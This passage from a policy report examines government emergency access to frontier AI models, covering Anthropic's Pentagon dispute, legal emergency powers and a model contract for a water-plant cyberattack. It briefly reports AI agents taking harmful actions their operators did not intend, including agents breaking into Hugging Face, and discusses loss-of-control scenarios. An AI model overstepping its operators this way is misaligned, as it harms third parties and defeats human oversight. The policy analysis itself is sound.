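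A refusal from the model's training is more worrying, because it interrupts a task midway. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government also feared that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products, Lawfare reported. But even if Anthropic accepted "any lawful use" as a contract term, a guardrail hidden in the weights would remain. The government's lawyers nearly admitted this when they wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said. Officials would learn more by testing the model on realistic emergency tasks, including ones a cautious developer might dislike.

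The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "lawful". If the law has fallen behind the technology, "any lawful use" covers uses that legislators never considered. For example, officials might use software to combine records, each legal to collect, into a detailed file on every resident of a city. The government can reply that Congress should close such a gap, not a software company through its contracts. That is fair when Congress has time to act. In an emergency it probably won't, so officials would decide for themselves what the law allowed, perhaps in secret.

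The government's argument is strongest when only one company has the model it needs, as with Mythos Preview in April, because officials can't turn to another supplier. If that company refused to help several hundred water plants under attack, its right to choose its customers would seem much less important than safe drinking water. Anthropic's actual refusal had no comparable effect. Neither limit covered defensive cyber work, and the company was offering Mythos to agencies while it was suing the Pentagon.

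### The companies' case

Developers argue that they know their products' limits better than any customer, that forced terms can make a product unsafe, and that both sides should keep to the terms they agreed to.

The claim to expertise is partly right. Anthropic trained Claude and has seen far more of its mistakes than the Pentagon has. In January Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the Pentagon runs its own evaluations and Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, so the Pentagon may eventually know more about how Claude performs in war.

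A developer's expertise also counts for more on weapons than on surveillance. Its doubts about whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer deserve weight because that is a technical question. AI engineers have no special authority on whether a government should monitor its own citizens on a large scale, which is mostly a question of law and values. Anthropic said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is a good reason for the company to refuse but gives the government little reason to defer to it.

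A forced change of terms also doesn't always make the product less safe. Removing a clause from a contract doesn't change the model's weights. The danger comes later, if somebody uses the model for a task it does badly. The Pentagon could reduce that danger with its own rules, such as requiring a person to approve every strike. A developer that can't monitor its customer can't check whether it follows such rules, so Anthropic understandably wanted a contractual promise. Forced retraining would be much more serious, because it changes the model itself.

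The companies have the stronger argument on keeping agreed terms, within limits. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov under the two restrictions since March 2025, and Anthropic had invested in security reviews and staff on that basis. But GenAI.mil was a new deployment, and a customer can reasonably ask for new terms in a new deal, or leave when the old one ends. It can't reasonably punish the supplier for refusing, particularly after the supplier has offered to help with the move.

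The two positions can usually coexist. The government can require its suppliers to allow every lawful use, and a company that objects can stop being a supplier. They conflict when there is no substitute and no time to find one. A standing access contract can make this less likely by sorting uses in advance. The developer might approve defensive scanning of any American utility without further permission, and name a few uses it will never support so that officials can arrange another supplier for those. Any use in between would need a named contact who answers at all hours and a default rule for when nobody does. This would resolve most of Michael's complaint about having to call Anthropic in real time.

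### Does a threat secure cooperation?

Anthropic rejected Hegseth's ultimatum, lost the business and sued. Private talks continued for at least a few days, and the California district court thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company. No such deal has been announced.

Other developers kept working with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the ban, and OpenAI and Google both joined the May agreements for classified networks. No frontier developer appears to have publicly withdrawn from government work since February. Even Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, gave government partners access and used its own money for some of the security work. So the boldest prediction by the government's critics, that its threats would drive AI companies away, has not come true in nine months.

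The threat may not have produced the cooperation. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers had never objected to his terms. If that was true, they were willing before he threatened anybody. They also had ordinary commercial reasons to sign, including that a competitor had just left the market.

Anthropic's customers clearly changed their behaviour. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to express fear or confusion about dealing with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. In March, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars were running late and some customers had cancelled their contracts. Companies were avoiding the supplier that the government had punished rather than the government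 itself.

Other claims about harm are still forecasts. Anthropic expects to lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026, if all the measures return. The injunction has so far prevented a test of that estimate. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

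Many of these predictions come from people who took Anthropic's side in court. Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief for the company, and so did Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to rehear the case. The breadth of this support is some evidence that the fear is sincere, but it can't show what companies will do.

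A simple calculation suggests when they might stay away. Suppose a developer expects $400 million of government revenue. If a dispute leads to punishment, it loses all of that and another $2 billion from private customers. With equal profit margins on both, government work is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × 400 > q × 2,000

where q is the chance of punishment. The developer should therefore stay away if q is above one in six. If the government's only response to a refusal were to end the contract, the second term would disappear and the work would be worthwhile at almost any q. These figures are invented, though they are roughly the size of Anthropic's own estimates. They indicate that the danger to cooperation comes mainly from punishments that reach a company's private business.

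Avoiding government work would not completely protect a developer, because the Defense Production Act also applies to companies with no federal contract. A cautious developer might instead limit its government work by offering agencies last year's model, declining to build a special version for classified networks, or assigning few engineers. Such choices would rarely make the news, but they would damage emergency access more than a public withdrawal from one contract. Officials could look for them by recording how long each developer takes to offer agencies a new model after it reaches private customers, and whether that delay is growing.

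AI developers' employees may react differently from their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but both companies later made deals with the Pentagon. The government may need these employees' help in a crisis and can't order them to stay in their jobs, so their distrust could matter even if every company signs an agreement.

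### Export controls and Nvidia's board

Two later episodes also bear on how far companies can trust the government. In October, Emil Michael vowed in an interview to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government (The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). Michael sits on the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that had demanded Anthropic's help after the visa applications, so companies had reason to take the threat seriously.

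Export controls restrict sending technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals. They can't make a developer supply a model or send an engineer, but they can hurt it badly by cutting off foreign customers and perhaps some of its own staff. Companies know the administration is prepared to use them because it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Those restrictions also kept Mythos 5 from American cyber defenders for a time, so using export controls as a punishment could take away the model that officials wanted the company to provide.

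A threat of this kind also works better when the target knows what it must do to avoid it. A developer can comply with a demand to report serious incidents within a day. If "cooperate" means agreeing to whatever officials ask for next, the developer can't tell whether a concession will protect it later, so it has more reason to prepare to resist.

According to a November news report, officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia's board. The Pentagon denied the report. A denied report is weak evidence of a plan, and discussion among officials falls far short of an order. The Act would also be poorly suited to this, because its priority and allocation powers do not cover how a company's directors vote. Officials could use it only as leverage, for example by threatening to redirect Nvidia's chips unless the board changed a decision.

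The report is still relevant to trust because Nvidia was already cooperating, as one of the eight companies in the May agreements. If the report was accurate, cooperation had not protected Nvidia from pressure. Even if it was false, Nvidia's directors could not easily dismiss it, because Hegseth had openly threatened another supplier with the same law in February. This matters especially for emergency planning because much of the computing a government might need runs on Nvidia's chips.

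### When the government and the companies get too close

Some critics worry about the opposite problem, that the government and the companies will become too close. Standing access relies on routine contact. An agency's analysts use a developer's model every day, the developer's engineers visit often, and officials come to rely on their advice. When the agency writes its next contract, it may ask those engineers what to require, and they will naturally describe something their own company sells. Officials who depend on a developer may also hesitate to investigate it. This is called *capture*, because the company steers the people who are supposed to supervise it.

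The February ban is evidence against the strongest version of this fear. At the time, Anthropic was the only company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Hegseth admired its product. The government still cut the company off within about a day of its public refusal. But Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration. A developer that shared the administration's aims could gain influence without a dispute that would reveal it, so this one case is weak evidence of how common capture is.

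An agency that avoided routine contact with developers would still depend on them in a crisis. It would have to believe whatever a developer told it about the model, because none of its own staff would know enough to check. Regular use lets officials learn the model's faults for themselves. The agency can limit capture by using at least two developers' models, keeping permanent staff who can test them, and barring suppliers' engineers from any part in purchasing.

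A president might also turn the arrangement against domestic opponents. In his January essay, Amodei called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Standing access could contribute to both. A system that searches the network logs of 500 utilities for intruders could, with different data and instructions, search citizens' messages for critics of the government. In the past this would have taken thousands of officials, any of whom might have refused or told a journalist, but with a model it might take only a few.

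The government answers that "all lawful uses" excludes illegal surveillance, and that a supplier's contract would not stop a president who was willing to break the law. It could add that citizens also suffer if their government lacks good tools during an attack. Both points are reasonable, but Lin's ruling makes the fear harder to dismiss. She found that officials had punished a company for criticising them, although the D.C. Circuit's different view of the motive leaves this finding in dispute. The law is also slow to protect people, as it took 34 days for her first order to take effect.

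A company's refusal is a weak safeguard on its own. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so a president refused by one company can usually try another. Executives who disliked a government might also misuse the power to refuse by withholding help from its lawful work. If all the developers agreed to refuse the same requests, they would be a stronger check on a president, but a few unelected executives would then be deciding national policy.

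Limiting what the arrangement can be used for would make it safer. A contract that lets CISA, which has no police powers, use a model to defend water plants and other infrastructure would be much harder to turn against a president's opponents than one that lets any agency use it for any lawful purpose. Developers would also have less reason to refuse the narrower contract.

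## Who may activate emergency access, and with what limits

Even when a contract limits a model to defending infrastructure, somebody has to decide that an emergency has begun. In the hypothetical timeline, that decision took three of the six days a well-prepared government needed. Clear rules can speed up the decision. They also make it harder for an official to declare an emergency for convenience or prolong one after the danger has passed.

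| Step | Choice to make | Abuse or delay it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Which facts count and who checks them | An invented crisis, or days of argument over a real one |
| Decision | Which official decides, and who stands in | Agencies waiting for one another |
| Written scope | Which model, how many chips, for what work | Network defence that turns into surveillance |
| Notice | Whom to call and how soon access must start | Hours lost looking for someone with authority |
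| Use | What records the agency keeps | Misuse that nobody can trace |
| Review | Who outside the agency checks its conduct | Officials judging themselves |
| Payment | The rate and the deadline | Free use of a company's property |
| Expiry | The end date and the test for renewal | A permanent emergency |

### Evidence and the decision

Developers can be slow to supply evidence. The security company Manifold Security has collected 59 public incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Reporting laws do not cover every incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to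 GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In a wave of attacks on water plants, officials should therefore rely mainly on reports from utilities, whose staff will be the first to know that a controller has locked them out.

The federal centre that tests frontier models could help establish whether the attackers were using AI. But it has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That would make the centre a weaker check on a president who wanted to exaggerate a crisis.

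Officials should need stronger evidence the longer they want access. Suppose 2,000 chips cost $5 an hour each, so the first two days cost $480,000. If the attack is real, starting two days earlier prevents $10 million of damage. Activation is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 5 per cent. These invented figures leave out the harm to displaced customers and the risk of misuse, both of which raise the threshold. They still support letting officials start a short first stage on weak evidence, with a stricter test for continuing.

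Only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), but a contract can define its own emergency and be activated without that declaration. The head of CISA could activate the contract within an hour. Because CISA would also receive the chips, its head would have a reason to overstate the danger. The contract could therefore end the access unless an official outside the agency confirms the decision within 48 hours.

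### Britain's emergency regulations

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary law in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in a war or terrorist attack, national security. The definition of human welfare includes the water supply, so an attack on several hundred water plants could easily qualify. The new rules must be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law must be too slow, too weak, or so uncertain that checking whether it can be relied on would cause serious delay.

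Normally the king makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property "with or without compensation". They cannot impose military service, ban strikes or create a crime that carries more than three months in prison. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights law, which usually requires some payment for property a government takes.

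The Act does not mention AI, but its wording is probably broad enough to cover an order to supply API access as well as chips. Geography is the bigger limit, because ministers could requisition a data centre in Bristol but would struggle to enforce an order for weights that an American developer keeps in the United States. No government appears to have used Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so there is no precedent for how a court would treat such an order.

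### The European Union's two modes

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, has two modes. In *vigilance mode*, officials monitor supplies that a developing crisis might disrupt. *Emergency mode*, used to respond to a crisis, adds stronger powers over companies. National governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, can activate either mode for up to six months at a time, on a proposal from the European Commission.

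In emergency mode, the Commission can send a company a *priority-rated request* to put certain supplies ahead of its other orders. The company can refuse if it gives good reasons, such as a lack of capacity or an unreasonable cost. If it accepts, the request becomes binding. Suppliers have much less room to refuse an American rated order.

The priority power probably does not cover AI services, because it applies to goods and API access is a service. The Act also excludes semiconductors, which have their own crisis rules under the EU's Chips Act. The Commission might be able to request finished servers, but installing them would take too long in a cyberattack. A European government would get help sooner from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, although the Reserve supplies experts and not models.

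The two modes would still be useful in an American contract. In a vigilance stage, CISA could test its accounts and ask developers how many chips they could free, without displacing any customer. China's Emergency Response Law has a similar sequence, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025): prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has adopted such a framework for AI emergencies.

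### From steel mills to data centres

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had exceeded his powers. A president's authority must come from Congress or the Constitution, and neither authorized this seizure.

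Courts now usually apply the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. If Congress has been silent, the extent of his power is uncertain. In 1952, the Defense Production Act still let the government requisition property, but the government called the Act's procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

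Suppose a president orders CISA to take temporary control of a private data centre during a wave of cyberattacks. He would argue that Congress authorised this through the Act's allocation power, which covers facilities. The owner would reply that the president is acting against the will of Congress, which let the requisition power lapse in 1953. The government would have a better case if it claimed only a share of the computing time, because that looks more like rationing than seizure. Leaving the owner's managers in place would not be enough to make that distinction, since Sawyer also told the steel companies' presidents to keep running their mills for the government.

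The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* 55 days after the seizure. A 14-day takeover would end well before a final ruling, so the owner's best hope would be an emergency injunction in the first few days.

Even when a takeover is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use, including temporarily. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well as rent. A cloud company could make the same argument. At $3 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips for 14 days costs about $10 million, and compensation for any customers who left permanently would be extra.

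The displaced customers would probably get nothing from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer with a valuable contract for some of a steelmaker's output sued after the government requisitioned all of it. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so it owed the buyer nothing. A business that lost its computing time could likewise be left with only the compensation promised in its cloud contract.

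### Proposals for AI emergencies

Most published proposals deal with emergencies in which AI is itself the danger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three scenarios: a developer automates its own research and loses control of the resulting system, a foreign power steals a powerful model's weights, or users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons.

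Wasil and colleagues suggest detecting such threats through regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers. They would combine these with government tests, company reports, whistleblowers and public information, including signs of sudden purchases of AI hardware. They also want a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency.

They would have the government halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours if a developer were losing control of its system. For stolen weights, they put most of the effort into prevention because nobody can recall a copied file. They recommend a permanent emergency unit, agreed triggers for each plan, and regular drills that officials use to improve the plans.

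The interviews would also help with emergency access, because an official who talks to a developer's researchers every month knows whom to call. The 48-hour powers would not help with this, because they stop a system without giving the government access to it.

Recent proposals have the same emphasis. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, while the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act is $10,000. In October Anthropic circulated a draft law that would let the government block dangerous deployments, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Neither proposal appears to give officials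 a right to use a developer's model.

The Kill Switch bill also shows how a trigger can be too narrow. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

A different approach is to list what a government must be able to do and check each ability against many possible crises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) identifies 65 of these abilities, including containing a model and coordinating with other countries. For each scenario, raters judge whether an ability is relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness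 and side effects.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 abilities, and all but one generally needed advance preparation. Loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 at once. Cyberattacks were somewhat easier to respond to, because existing institutions could supply several of the abilities at short notice. This is weak evidence, since the researchers did the ratings themselves and rated each ability at most twice. The method also does not specify triggers. Its most practical advice is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which requires few resources and would shorten the decision step.

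### What exercises have tested

In June 2024 CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings companies and agencies together, ran a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 experts from government and industry. Participants discussed how they would share information and coordinate after an attack involving an AI system. A second exercise followed that September. CISA used the results to write a playbook for sharing information voluntarily, which it published in January 2025.

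No published exercise appears to have tested whether a developer could give an agency emergency access to a model and chips. The computing reserve's 2024 tabletop exercise came closest, but it concerned scientific computing for natural and industrial disasters. A useful exercise would test the rules for activation as well as the technical connection. For example, the official who must decide could be on a plane, two utilities could give conflicting reports, and the developer could object to one of CISA's requests.

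### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House Accord

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work. Its recommendations are therefore due around 12 February 2027.

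According to Asianet Newsable, the force has set up committees on reporting and response, protecting critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is designing the system for developers to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Under its charter, the force is also to consider whether the law should require such reports, Hindustan Times reported. Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in an interview reported by MeriTalk that officials were considering how to check developers' safety claims independently.

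The day after the force adopted its charter, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for developers. It recommends severity scores, drills and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But it defines an incident as an AI agent doing something significant that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to do. Under that definition, a developer would have no incident to report if foreign attackers directed a model against water plants.

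Much of this work is based on the voluntary White House Accord, signed on 29 September. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on it. The signatories promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the results, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies do not have to use a common auditor or testing method.

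Neither the quoted text of the accord nor the published accounts of the force's charter promise the government chips, models or engineers in an emergency, although the White House has released few details of the charter. The response committee could still propose access terms by February. The accord would be a convenient place to put them because its signatories have agreed to meet and set standards, but it is not legally binding. Six companies signed it, but Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the cloud computing a government might need, did not.

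### A 14-day activation

Suppose attackers lock operators out of water plants in five states, and CISA already has a contract with a developer. Its emergency clauses could be short:

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Confirmed attacks on water systems in at least three states within 72 hours, and a written finding that CISA's normal capacity is too small |
| Decision | CISA's director or named deputy activates; the national cyber director confirms within 48 hours or access ends |
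| Scope | One named model and up to 2,000 chips, to find and repair faults in water systems; no police, intelligence or military use, and no retraining |
| Notice | A call and a written order to the developer's duty officer; access within six hours |
| Records | CISA logs every request and tells the developer about any new type of use; an independent reviewer can read the logs |
| Objection | Work within the scope continues during a dispute, unless the developer's engineer certifies a risk of physical harm; disputed new uses wait; the reviewer decides within 12 hours |
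| Payment | $5 per chip-hour, with undisputed sums due in 30 days |
| Expiry | Access ends after 14 days; one seven-day extension requires fresh evidence and the national cyber director's approval |

The two sides could choose a retired judge as the reviewer, with a technical adviser, when they sign the contract. The judge and the adviser each need a security clearance and a substitute, so that someone is always available to meet the 12-hour deadline.

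CISA's director signs the order at 11 a.m. on Monday, and the developer pauses some of its own experiments to open access by 5 p.m. The national cyber director confirms the decision on Wednesday morning.

On day 5, CISA suspects that an employee at one utility helped the attackers, and it asks to use the model to search staff emails. The developer objects that this is police work. The email search is on hold while the model keeps examining controllers at every plant. The reviewer allows CISA to check the affected controller's login records but not the emails. If officials still want the emails, they can ask the FBI to investigate under its own legal powers.

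On day 7, a developer's engineer notices that the model is recommending an unsafe pressure setting for one brand of pump. She certifies a risk of physical harm and immediately suspends repairs to that brand, even though repairs are within the scope. Other repairs continue. A developer could abuse this exception to avoid work it dislikes, so the contract should impose a penalty if the reviewer finds that the engineer had no reasonable basis for the suspension. The parties can settle disputes about money after the emergency.

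By the end of day 8, most plants are running normally and CISA releases 1,000 of its 2,000 chips. Over the 14 days, it uses 528,000 chip-hours and pays $2.64 million, instead of the $3.36 million it would have cost to keep all the chips.

The accounts close automatically at the end of day 14. CISA keeps its findings. The developer deletes the utilities' data within a week and confirms the deletion in writing. The reviewer publishes a report within 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

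If the attacks are continuing, CISA must request an extension by day 12, so that officials can decide before access runs out. To keep access after 21 days, CISA needs an ordinary contract or a separate legal order. Its lawyers should start negotiating on day 1, because a new contract took 30 days in the cold timeline.
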